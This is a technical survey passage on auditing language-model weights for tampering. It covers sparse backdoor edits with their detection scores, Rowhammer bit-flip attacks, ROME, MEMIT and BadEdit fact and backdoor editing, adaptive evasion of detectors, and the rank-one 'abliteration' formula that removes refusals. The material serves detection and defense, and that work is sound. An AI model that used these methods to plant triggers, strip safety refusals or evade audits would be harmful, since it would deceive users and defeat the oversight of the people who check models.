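Tanveer planted a backdoor in Phi-2 that makes the model print a short marker. The edit changed 6,092 of the model's 2,779,683,840 stored values. The changed values are all in the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output projection, which turns the last layer's vector into a score for each possible next token. The whole change has a norm of 0.346, and the largest change to a single weight, 0.094, accounts for about 7% of the squared norm.

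The edit barely changed the model's predictions on ordinary text. Tanveer measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original and edited models, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The mean over eight prompts was 0.000015, and both models ranked the same token first at every position. Two harmless GPT-2 fine-tunes that differed only in their random seed had a mean divergence of 0.0566, about 3,770 times as much. GPT-2 is a different model, so this is only a rough guide to normal variation. The test also used only eight prompts, and it compared predictions within fixed texts rather than complete answers.

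The weight difference was conspicuous, with an outlier score of 226.27. Tanveer's row check flagged three rows, covering both altered matrices, while a check based on the SVD flagged only one of the two. After Tanveer rounded the weights to 8-bit precision, the model produced only about two-thirds of the marker. Both halves of Hong and colleagues' dilemma therefore applied to the edit, which was small enough for rounding to damage but still easy to spot for anyone with the base checkpoint.

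Tanveer compared six edited models with their base checkpoints, and Phi-2 was the most successful. The outlier score in the table is the highest for any row.

| Model | Produced the hidden output | Mean KL divergence | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Yes | 0.000015 | 226.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 0.133 | 41.84 |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 4.678 | 27.92 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | No | 0.0025 | 91.74 |
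| Gemma-2-2B | No | 0.124 | 95.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 0.224 | 104.91 |

All six scores are far above Tanveer's cut-off of 3, but they don't correspond to the edits' effects. The three edits that failed to produce the hidden output scored higher than two of the three that worked. Phi-4-mini has the lowest score, although the edit badly damaged its ability to predict ordinary text. The score measures how much a change is concentrated in a few rows, and a harmless or failed change can be just as concentrated as a working backdoor.

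### Tanveer's scanner

Tanveer also built a scanner that can check suspect models without a base checkpoint. It feeds the model rare and special tokens, looks for unusual internal activity, and then places the most promising tokens in chat prompts to see whether the model responds with something like a request to run a program. If a base checkpoint is available, the scanner also compares the weights. It then labels the model backdoored, suspicious or clean. It labels a model backdoored only if the model produces a dangerous-looking action, so unusual weights alone are not enough.

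Tanveer reports results for 22 models.

| | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", as it did all 17 clean models, so that label doesn't help identify backdoored models in this group. The false positive rate is zero if only "backdoored" counts as an alarm, and 100% if "suspicious" counts too.

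Even the second reading is weak evidence. Tanveer refined the scanner's rules on these same models, and several of the backdoored ones were variants of a single Llama edit. Zero false alarms on 17 new clean models would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 16%. The cohort also provides little evidence about subtracting a base checkpoint, because most scans skipped that step.

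An audit can still go wrong when the auditor subtracts the base weights. In a separate test, Tanveer compared three modified versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the same base checkpoint. One had a backdoor written directly into its MLP weights, one had learned a backdoor from poisoned data through a LoRA adapter, and one had a harmless LoRA adaptation.

| Model | Matrices changed | Outlier score |
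|---|---|---|
| Backdoor written into the weights | 3 | 20.43 |
| Backdoor learned from poisoned data | 196 | 14.64 |
| Harmless adaptation | 196 | 14.08 |

The check flagged all three. By these measures, the harmless adaptation is almost indistinguishable from the poisoned one, even though Tanveer trained it on only half as many examples. Only the directly written backdoor looks different, because it changes just three matrices. A behavioural test instead picked out the poisoned model. When Tanveer prompted the two backdoored models for text they might have memorised, the model trained on poisoned data revealed its hidden phrase in 31 of 39 attempts, and the directly edited one never did.

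Tanveer also simulated an adaptive attacker, who knows how the detector works and shapes the edit to evade it. None of nine attempts to insert a backdoor under constraints taken from the detectors produced the hidden output. One of the nine had also failed without the constraints, so only eight failures are informative, and all eight used the same basic method. They show that the constraints made this method less effective, but a different method might still succeed.

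### A handful of hidden units

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, applied the idea of little-used neurons to language models that operate computers as agents. They rewrote seven of the more than 12,000 hidden units in the last MLP block of Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-8B. In recorded agent sessions that contained the trigger, the edited model predicted the attacker's full output at least 98.8% of the time, and it never did so in sessions without the trigger. They also edited a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which then completed 37 of 88 tasks on a benchmark of terminal work, down from 41, a drop unlikely to make anyone suspect tampering.

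These edits leave traces in the weights, and Zeng and colleagues tested whether auditors could find them without a base checkpoint. They gave two AI models 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints, one at a time, with two hours for each checkpoint.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Called edited | Called clean | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
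| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both rarely flagged a clean model as edited. GPT-6 Astra caught more of the edits but never judged a clean checkpoint to be clean, so its results, like those of Tanveer's scanner, could be evidence that a model had been edited but not that it was clean. Claude Opus 5.5 did judge models to be clean, including 47 of the 114 edited ones.

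Zeng and colleagues also built a simple statistical detector. It checks the last MLP block for hidden units with unusually large or small weights, for gate and up rows that point in the same direction, and for units that push the output towards one particular token. It flagged 32 of 35 edited test checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%), with an AUC of 0.98. The edited checkpoints in the training and test sets came from the same three base models and the same family of edits, so the detector may do worse on other models or edits.

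The false positive rate would also cause problems on a large model hub. If one model in 1,000 had such an edit, the detector would flag about 106 clean models for every backdoored one it caught. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a suspect model with its declared base model, because fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while their edits make large changes to a few rows and columns.

Liu and colleagues measured an edit to Llama-3.2-1B that rewrites only one hidden unit in the last block. The unit has 6,144 weights (0.0005% of the model), close to the 6,092 that Tanveer changed in Phi-2. An AI agent running on DeepSeek Flash made the edit from a plain-language description of the backdoor. When a section sign (§) stands alone at the end of the prompt, the edited model calls 99.8% of positive film reviews and 100% of positive business reviews negative. Error rates on similar inputs without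 the exact trigger rose by no more than 0.05 percentage points, and results on normal reviews and the GSM8K maths problems didn't change.

An auditor who has the base checkpoint and expects the model to be an exact copy of it can find this edit easily. Only one of the gate projection's 8,192 rows has changed, which gives an outlier score of √8,191, or about 90.5. In the down projection, the edit alters one column, which changes one entry in each of the 2,048 rows. No row stands out in the same way, so the auditor has to check columns as well as rows.

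Fine-tuning on top of such an edit would make it harder to find, but a concentrated edit can be visible at a norm where a spread-out one is not. The table gives the approximate norm at which each of three kinds of rank-one edit becomes visible in the earlier example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in which fine-tuning acts like random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 per weight.

| Edit | Where to look | Norm needed |
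|---|---|---|
| One entry | Individual entries | 0.0006 |
| One row | Norms of rows | 0.002 |
| Whole matrix | Singular values | 0.0064 |

A single-entry change of six standard deviations, or 0.0006, stands out because noise alone would produce one that large somewhere in the matrix only about 3% of the time. An edit to a whole row becomes visible when it moves each weight by about a third of a standard deviation, which raises the row's outlier score to about 5. In all three cases, the SVD reveals an edit only when the edit's norm reaches 0.0064, so an auditor who looks only at singular values could miss a single-entry edit ten times as large as the smallest one an entry-by-entry check would find. Real fine-tuning changes weights less evenly than this noise does, as the harmless adaptation's score of 14.08 shows, so edits must be larger to be detected in practice.

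### A single flipped bit

The smallest possible edit to a stored model flips one bit of one weight, and its effect depends on which bit is flipped. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 for the fraction. Flipping the last fraction bit changes the weight by less than one part in eight million. Flipping the first exponent bit turns 0.02 into about 7 × 10³⁶. Both edits change one weight and have rank one, but the first has a negligible norm and the second a huge one.

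Many models store weights as 8-bit integers to save memory, which greatly narrows the range of changes a bit flip can make. In a common scheme, 127 steps represent the largest weight in the matrix, and a flip can move a weight by at most 128 steps, so the change can't be much bigger than that largest weight.

Attackers can flip bits without touching the model's file. One technique, Rowhammer, repeatedly accesses the same rows of a memory chip until the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. *TBT* (2019) introduced backdoors that need only a small number of bit flips in main memory once the model is in use. Hong and colleagues cite it as their example of a change large enough to stand out. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) carried out a complete attack on real hardware, after finding that earlier proposals had overestimated how precisely Rowhammer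 can flip bits.

By 2025, researchers had reduced the number of bit flips to one. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single flip can backdoor a classifier with full-precision weights, although *BridgeHammer* (2026) says this holds for some models. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, 2025) achieved the same with lower-precision weights. Across three image datasets, its attack success rate averaged 98.9%, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.0%.

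Performing the flip on a real machine is harder. Memory chips differ in which bits Rowhammer can flip, and Rowhammer may also flip nearby bits, which can break the model. For these reasons, *ROBBIN* (2026) argues that earlier results typically reflect one favourable outcome on one device and do not carry over to other chips.

The single-bit results for large language models concern damage, not backdoors. *TFL* (2026) cites work in which one flip severely damaged Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, and other work in which fewer than 25 flips bypassed a model's safety training. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026), Wang, Larson and colleagues simulated flips in three language models. They used five methods, each selecting 64 promising bits per model, and tested the bits one at a time.

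The damage varied widely between models and selection methods. With one method, 62 of the 64 flips cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by at least half, but none of the flips that the same method chose for Gemma-2-2B cut its accuracy by even a tenth. A different method found three flips that halved Gemma's accuracy. Some flips had subtler effects. At least 14 of the 64 that one method chose for Llama-2-7B made the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions, while its accuracy fell by less than a tenth. Wang and colleagues also flipped the same bits in models that add image processing to these language models, and many of the flips were damaging there too.

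A Rowhammer attack changes only the copy of the model in the computer's working memory. The file on disk still matches its hash, its signature is still valid, and comparing it with the base checkpoint shows no difference, although a hash check or comparison would reveal a bit flipped in the file itself. To find the change, an auditor would have to read the weights back from the running machine's memory and compare those instead. The auditor would also have to repeat the check, because a bit could flip after it. Reloading the model from the clean file restores the original weights but erases the evidence.

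## Rank-one edits to stored facts

The best-known rank-one edits come from research on changing the facts stored in a language model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one fact by adding a rank-one matrix to a single weight matrix. They wanted to find out how language models store facts, but warned that direct editing could also insert misinformation or bias.

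### Where a model looks up a fact

A fact in this research has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle". To find the computation that retrieves the object, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 such statements. They added noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored internal vectors to their original values, one at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability each one recovered.

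Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, the MLP blocks accounted for up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about a subject when the model processes the end of its name.

ROME edits the down projection of one of these MLPs. The input to this matrix, W, is a vector k of hidden-unit activations, and the MLP adds the output Wk to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory of key–value pairs, where the key k represents a subject and the value Wk encodes what the model has stored about it. Changing a key's value changes the stored facts about that subject.

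### The ROME update

ROME first computes the subject's key by running the model on 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name and averaging the hidden-unit activity at the last token.

The next step is to find the new value, without changing any weights yet. A gradient search looks for a vector v that makes the model give the wanted object, such as Paris for the Space Needle, when v replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to the originals, to preserve the rest of the subject's description.

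Finally, ROME changes W so that k retrieves v, which requires ΔW·k = v − Wk. Many matrices meet this condition. ROME chooses the one that least disturbs the output for ordinary keys x, measured by the average of |ΔW·x|² over a large sample of Wikipedia text. This choice has an exact formula:

ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C is the covariance of ordinary keys, the average of xxᵀ over the sample, and it is large in the directions that ordinary keys use most. The update is the outer product of v − Wk and C⁻¹k, divided by a number, so it has rank one. Its effect on any input x is

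ΔW·x = (v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction at the end is the share of the edit that x receives. It equals 1 when x = k, so the subject gets exactly the new value.

A two-dimensional example shows what C does. Let C = diag(4, 1), which means that the first coordinate of ordinary keys has a mean square of 4 and the second a mean square of 1. Let k = (1, 1) and v − Wk = (0, 1), so the edit has to add 1 to the second output. Then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1) and kᵀC⁻¹k = 1.25, which gives

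```
ΔW  =  [ 0     0   ]
       [ 0.2   0.8 ]
```

The edit adds the required 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 to the output for the input (1, 1). Four fifths of this comes from the second coordinate, which is typically smaller in ordinary inputs. Without C, the smallest change with the same effect on this input would have (0.5, 0.5) in the second row. ROME's change has a larger Frobenius norm, 0.82 compared with 0.71, but it alters the outputs for ordinary inputs less, by a mean square of 4 × 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.80 compared with 1.25.

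Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, to test ROME. An edit counted as successful if the model then gave the false object a higher probability than the true one. They also tried reworded prompts and checked whether the model still preferred the right answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

| Model | False object preferred | With reworded prompts | Similar subjects still right |
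|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, after editing | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, before editing | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, after editing | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

GPT-J is an open model with 6 billion weights. Ordinary fine-tuning of one of its layers also inserted every false statement, but the model then answered correctly for only 10.3% of similar subjects. ROME's edits affect other facts less, but they may not carry over to the reverse question. After an edit to the Space Needle's location, the model may still name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's landmark, because it stores each direction of the association separately.

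General benchmarks are unlikely to reveal such an edit. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) used ROME to insert misinformation into Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the average score fell by no more than 1.3 percentage points on any of four tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### Many facts at once

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its results deteriorate with repeated use. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma et al., 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts together and spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). MEMIT computes what the residual stream should contain after layer 8 and edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of what is missing. It then runs the model again, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest.

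Within each layer, MEMIT uses a softer version of the ROME formula:

ΔW = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of R are the changes wanted in their values. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME requires the edited weights to produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones. In the two-dimensional example, MEMIT's formula gives a second row of about (0.11, 0.44). This row has the same direction as ROME's, but k receives only 56% of the wanted change.

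After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J preferred the false object in 98.9% of cases with the original prompts and 88.6% with reworded ones. With 10,000 successive ROME edits, the figure for the original prompts was 50.2%. The rank of a MEMIT update in any one matrix is at most the number of facts edited. Editing a few dozen facts therefore produces a low-rank change, but 10,000 are enough to reach the maximum rank of 4,096 in GPT-J's down projections.

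### A backdoor made by editing

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same approach to plant a backdoor, treating the trigger as the subject and the hidden behaviour as the fact. One key–value pair is not enough, because the trigger has to work in any sentence and its key varies with the surrounding text. BadEdit uses 15 example texts, with and without the trigger, and edits three consecutive layers with a MEMIT-style formula. The edit took 120 seconds for GPT-2 XL and 380 seconds for GPT-J.

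The table gives the attack success rate for four hidden behaviours when the trigger was a rare string of letters. The right-hand columns show the rate after further training on clean data. For the first two behaviours, the clean data was the full training set for the task, and for the other two, a general set of instructions and answers.

| Hidden behaviour | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | GPT-2 XL, after training | GPT-J, after training |
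|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls film reviews negative | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.3% |
| Labels news stories as sport | 99.95% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.1% |
| Gives Hungarian as a person's mother tongue | 99.8% | 99.97% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Replies negatively when asked for an opinion | 96.4% | 96.9% | 82.5% | 84.4% |

The edit had very little effect on other abilities. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL classified 86.12% of clean film reviews correctly before the edit and 86.08% after it. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, its share of exactly correct answers fell from 44.5% to 44.3%. When Li and colleagues instead planted the film-review backdoor by fine-tuning the whole model on 67,349 reviews, half of them poisoned, the CoQA score fell to 31.6%.

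The backdoor was less reliable when the wording of the task changed. When a prompt with no worked examples offered the label "Bad" instead of "Negative", the attack success rate on film reviews fell to 61.5% for GPT-2 XL and 58.3% for GPT-J. In *MEGen*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in a chat version of Llama 2 with a similar method, using fewer than 30 examples.

BadEdit makes a low-rank edit, but not a sparse one. It changed about 31 million weights in GPT-2 XL, or 2% of the model, and about 200 million in GPT-J, or 3%. These figures match the full size of three down projections. The change to each matrix has a rank of at most 30, because the edit uses at most 30 keys, 15 from texts with the trigger and up to 15 from texts without it. Li and colleagues considered two defences, fine-tuning and screening training data for poisoned examples. They did not consider comparing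 the weights with a base checkpoint, which would easily reveal three low-rank changes in an otherwise identical model.

### Reading an edit from the weight difference

A single ROME edit is even more conspicuous to an auditor who has the exact base checkpoint. Only one matrix differs, and its weight difference has a single nonzero singular value, apart from rounding errors. None of the harmless updates described earlier looks like this. But correcting an outdated fact with ROME would leave the same pattern, so the auditor still has to find out what the edit does.

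The formula itself provides a way to do this. Multiplying the update by C cancels the C⁻¹ inside it:

ΔW·C = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every row of the result is a multiple of the subject's key. In the two-dimensional example, the row (0.2, 0.8) becomes (0.8, 0.8), which is a multiple of k = (1, 1). An auditor can run the base checkpoint on a list of names and see whose key matches.

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, extended this to edits of many facts at once. The rank of ΔW normally equals the number of facts, and the strongest right singular vectors of ΔW·C span the space containing their keys. Their method scores each candidate name by how much of its key lies in this space. They tested it on GPT-J, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using MEMIT or AlphaEdit to make batches of 10 to 100 edits. AlphaEdit is a later method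 that confines its changes to directions that ordinary keys hardly use. Their method identified 93–100% of the edited subjects on average. A comparison method that used only the models' outputs did nearly as well on some batches of 10, but its average on batches of 100 ranged from 43% to 96%.

An auditor who knows which subject was edited still has to find which fact about it changed. Sun and colleagues put each subject into a list of possible prompts and looked for the one where the edited model's prediction was much more certain than the base checkpoint's. For MEMIT edits on CounterFact, the right prompt was among the top 20 in 94–99% of cases. On a harder set of questions, the range was 55–90%. Once the auditor has the right prompt, they can run it on the base checkpoint to get the original answer.

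Sun and colleagues present this mainly as a privacy problem, since a developer who edits a model to remove someone's personal data may help others find it. They add that auditors could use the method to check that an edit described as a correction does nothing else. Both uses require the candidate lists to include the right subjects and prompts. The auditor also needs an estimate of C, but in the MEMIT tests the method reached its full accuracy with only 100 text samples.

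An adaptive attacker can hide which subjects were edited. When the edits were disguised to defeat this analysis, the average position of the 100 true subjects in the ranking went from 51, which is almost perfect, to 394, while 96% of the edits still worked. The disguise doesn't raise the rank of the update, so the auditor would still see that someone had edited the model.

### After fine-tuning or merging

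Fine-tuning an edited model adds a second change, so ΔW becomes the sum of the edit and the fine-tuning update. A LoRA adapter that modifies only the attention matrices doesn't affect ΔW for the edited MLP matrix, which still has a single nonzero singular value. An adapter of rank r that modifies the edited matrix raises the rank of ΔW to at most r + 1, and the spectrum alone no longer shows which direction is the edit. Full fine-tuning changes the matrix in all the remaining directions, so the edit stands out only if its singular value exceeds the spectral threshold set by the fine-tuning update.

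Merging combines several fine-tunes of the same base checkpoint into one model, often by averaging their weights. Suppose one of four models contains a rank-one edit, and the fine-tuning changes in all four behave like independent noise of equal size. Averaging reduces the edit to a quarter of its strength but the noise only to a half, so the edit becomes half as strong relative to the noise. Adding all four models' weight changes to the base checkpoint keeps the edit at its original strength but doubles the noise, which gives the same ratio. The two merges affect behaviour differently, because an edit at a quarter of its strength may no longer change the model's answer.

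Fine-tuning can also weaken the edited behaviour. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited several models, fine-tuned them on unrelated reasoning tasks and checked which edits still worked. The table shows the success rate of 100 MEMIT edits.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.1% | 88.8% | 98.0% |
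| GPT-2 XL | 80.0% | 58.4% | 81.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% |

Full fine-tuning removed most of the edits from Llama-2-7B and hardly any from the other two models. AlphaEdit's edits generally decayed more than MEMIT's. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also found that survival can depend on the editing method. Cheng and colleagues removed edits more effectively when they fine-tuned only the edited layers, but this modestly reduced performance on the new task.

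These experiments measured behaviour, not the singular values of ΔW, so they do not show whether an edit becomes undetectable before or after it stops working. The GPT-J results are the most worrying for an auditor because full fine-tuning changed the matrices that held the edits, which makes the edits harder to pick out, yet nearly all of them still worked. BadEdit's backdoors also mostly survived full fine-tuning on clean data. Li and colleagues chose rare triggers partly to help the backdoors survive, since clean training data seldom contains such triggers.

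### Without the base checkpoint

Some detectors need no base checkpoint because they examine a model's outputs and internal activity, instead of its weights, as it answers a question about a particular fact. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* reports that a small classifier of this type can detect ROME and MEMIT edits. But the auditor has to suspect the right fact to ask about it.

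Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to recover the edited object, such as Paris in the Space Needle example, from the weights alone. Their method, EditScope, inserts one edited matrix after another into the model and trains other weights, usually in the same layer, until the model names the object of each edit. The input is always the same five meaningless tokens, so it contains no information about the edit.

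They trained it on 600 edits covering 20 relations, such as a person's employer or a company's headquarters. They then tested it on new edits to the same relations and on edits to 11 relations not in the training data.

| Editing method | Model | Right object, same relations | Right object, new relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% |
| ROME | Llama-3-8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
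| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

Youssef and colleagues think EditScope works because ROME overdoes the edit, giving the new object an extremely high probability. AlphaEdit overdoes its edits less, and EditScope almost always fails on them.

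The high scores also depend on favourable conditions. Every test matrix contained an edit, so the results do not include a false positive rate. The training matrices were edited versions of the same original matrix, so whoever builds the tool needs the original weights. An auditor who had those weights could instead subtract them from the edited weights to find the edit. EditScope would be most useful if someone with the original weights trained it once and passed it on to auditors without them.

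In a separate test, a simple classifier picked the correct relation from 30 candidates 64.9% of the time for GPT-2 XL, 57.2% for GPT-J and 26.6% for Llama-3-8B. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

The auditor also has to know which matrix to examine. In the two GPT models, edited matrices stand out because their rows resemble each other more than before the edit. Every row of a rank-one update is a multiple of the same vector, and in these models more than 80% of the rows moved in the same direction along it. In GPT-2 XL, the average cosine similarity between rows rose by a factor of more than 175 for one relation. In Llama-3-8B, about half the rows moved each way, and this increase in similarity did not appear.

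### Removing the strongest directions

Youssef and colleagues also used the SVD to undo edits. They decomposed the edited matrix itself, W + ΔW, removed its k strongest rank-one parts and put the rest, which they call a bottom-rank approximation, back into the model. The method relies on the edit being strong enough to appear among the top parts. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest part was nearly identical to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 between their closest rows. The similarity was 0.77 for GPT-J and only 0.20 for Llama-3-8B, where the edit was spread over several parts.

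A reversal counted as successful if the model's next token matched the one it had produced before the edit. The table gives the best result for ROME edits with up to 15 parts removed.

| Model | Parts removed | Original answer restored | Edited answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

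An auditor wouldn't know the best number of parts in advance, but the results changed little between 10 and 15. Removing the edit was easier than restoring the original answer, though some of the wrong answers were close to the original. For example, Llama-3-8B completed "Tim Tebow plays" with the New York Mets before the edit and with the New York Jets after the reversal. On six general language tasks, the model did about as well after reversal as it had with the edit in place, but this comparison does not show whether the reversed model is as good as the original.

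The other editing methods were mostly harder to undo. The best reversal rate for single MEMIT edits was 54.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and 74.8% on Mistral-7B. For AlphaEdit, it was 81% on GPT-2 XL after removing 475 parts, and 64% on Llama-3-8B after removing 2,162 of the matrix's 4,096 parts. Changes that avoid the directions ordinary keys use are evidently also less prominent in the spectrum.

The same operation can help distinguish an edited matrix from an untouched one. Youssef and colleagues gave the models 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages, removed between 0 and 15 parts, and counted the different continuations each passage produced. GPT-J averaged 1.37 continuations with the original weights and 2.46 with edited weights. Llama-3-8B averaged 1.36 and 1.84. They did not turn these averages into a detector with a measured false positive rate, and they compared the edited weights with the original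 weights, not with harmless fine-tunes. Intruder dimensions from harmless LoRA training might also raise the count.

Reversing edits by removing the dominant singular directions can erase useful corrections along with malicious edits. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, found that each edit occupies only a few of these directions. When the number of edits was moderate, they could reverse chosen edits and keep the others.

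Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on a shared subset of weights, whichever fact they change. A single mask trained over the edited weights reversed 80% of the edits used in training and more than 70% of new ones. Applying the mask during editing cut the success rate of new edits from 98% to 38%. They conclude that these methods suppress the original fact instead of overwriting it.

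Changes to the prompt alone can also recover the original answers. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) optimised additions to the prompt and recovered 80.07% of held-out edited facts across three models and five editing methods, a relative improvement of 9.58% over methods that reverse edits in the weights. Additions made of ordinary text recovered 49.0%. The optimised prompts also improved factual recall in unedited models by 53.9% on average, so an answer that changes under such a prompt is not evidence of an edit.

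## Rank-one changes to a model's general conduct

ROME edits affect what a model answers about one subject. Rank-one changes can also affect how a model behaves on any topic, without a trigger. The two well-studied cases are an edit that stops a chat model from refusing harmful requests and fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers that makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions.

### Removing refusals

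Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They found that refusal in each model largely depended on a single direction in the residual stream. When they erased this direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones; one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

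An editor can make the erasure permanent by changing the weights. If r is the direction, written as a vector of length 1, the editor replaces every writer matrix W, and the embedding matrix, with

W(edited) = W − r(rᵀW)

which gives the weight difference

ΔW = −r(rᵀW)

Each entry of rᵀW is the component of one column of W along r, and the edit subtracts that component from the column. Because rᵀr = 1, multiplying the edited matrix on the left by rᵀ gives rᵀW − rᵀW = 0, so the matrix's output has no component along r for any input.

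ΔW is the outer product of r and rᵀW, so it has rank one. Its singular value is the length of rᵀW, its right singular vector is rᵀW scaled to length 1, and its left singular vector is r (up to sign). The first two depend on W and differ from matrix to matrix. The left singular vector is the same in every layer, because the editor uses the same r throughout. With r = (0.6, 0.8), two different writer matrices change as follows:

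```
W₁ = [ 2   1 ]      ΔW₁ = [ -1.2  -1.8 ]
     [ 1   3 ]            [ -1.6  -2.4 ]

W₂ = [ 0   5 ]      ΔW₂ = [ -2.4  -1.8 ]
     [ 5   0 ]            [ -3.2  -2.4 ]
```

Every column of both changes is a multiple of (0.6, 0.8), while the rows are multiples of (2, 3) in one and (4, 3) in the other. If an auditor places the weight differences of all the writer matrices side by side, the resulting wide matrix still has rank one. ROME changes only one matrix, and an ordinary LoRA fine-tune gives each matrix its own directions, so neither produces this pattern. (Model files usually store the embedding matrix with one row per token, in which case r appears there as the right singular vector.)

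The edit is far from sparse, because it changes nearly all of the roughly 336 million weights in the 32 writer matrices in the layers of Llama-3.2-1B. These matrices hold more than a quarter of the model's weights. Yet anyone who has the base checkpoint can reproduce the edit from just the 2,048 numbers in r. If a matrix writes equally strongly in all 2,048 directions, removing one direction reduces its squared norm by 1/2,048, so the norm of ΔW is about 2.2% of the norm of W.

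The edit may also be detectable without the base checkpoint, because each edited matrix has a singular value of zero, or close to zero after rounding, with r as its left singular vector. MLP down projections have more columns than rows and would normally write in every direction, so finding the same direction missing from all of them would be suspicious.

Arditi and colleagues tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests. Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of them, up from 7.0%. Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6%, up from zero, when it had its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). Without that prompt, it complied with 79.9%.

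Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a cosine similarity of 0.39 between the direction for refusing harmful requests and one for refusing harmless requests, compared with 0.70 between two estimates of the first direction. Newer tools for removing refusals may erase several directions, which raises the rank of ΔW, or use a different direction in each layer, so that the layers' edits no longer share a left singular vector. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), however, kept to one direction when it applied the formula to GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model whose layers contain many alternative MLPs called experts. It used the same r for every expert's matrix.

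### Identifying these models from their weights

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) reports that people publish versions of major open models with the refusals removed, commonly called "abliterated" models, within days of the originals' release. Hurtado built an audit that compares a suspect model with a trusted base checkpoint in two ways.

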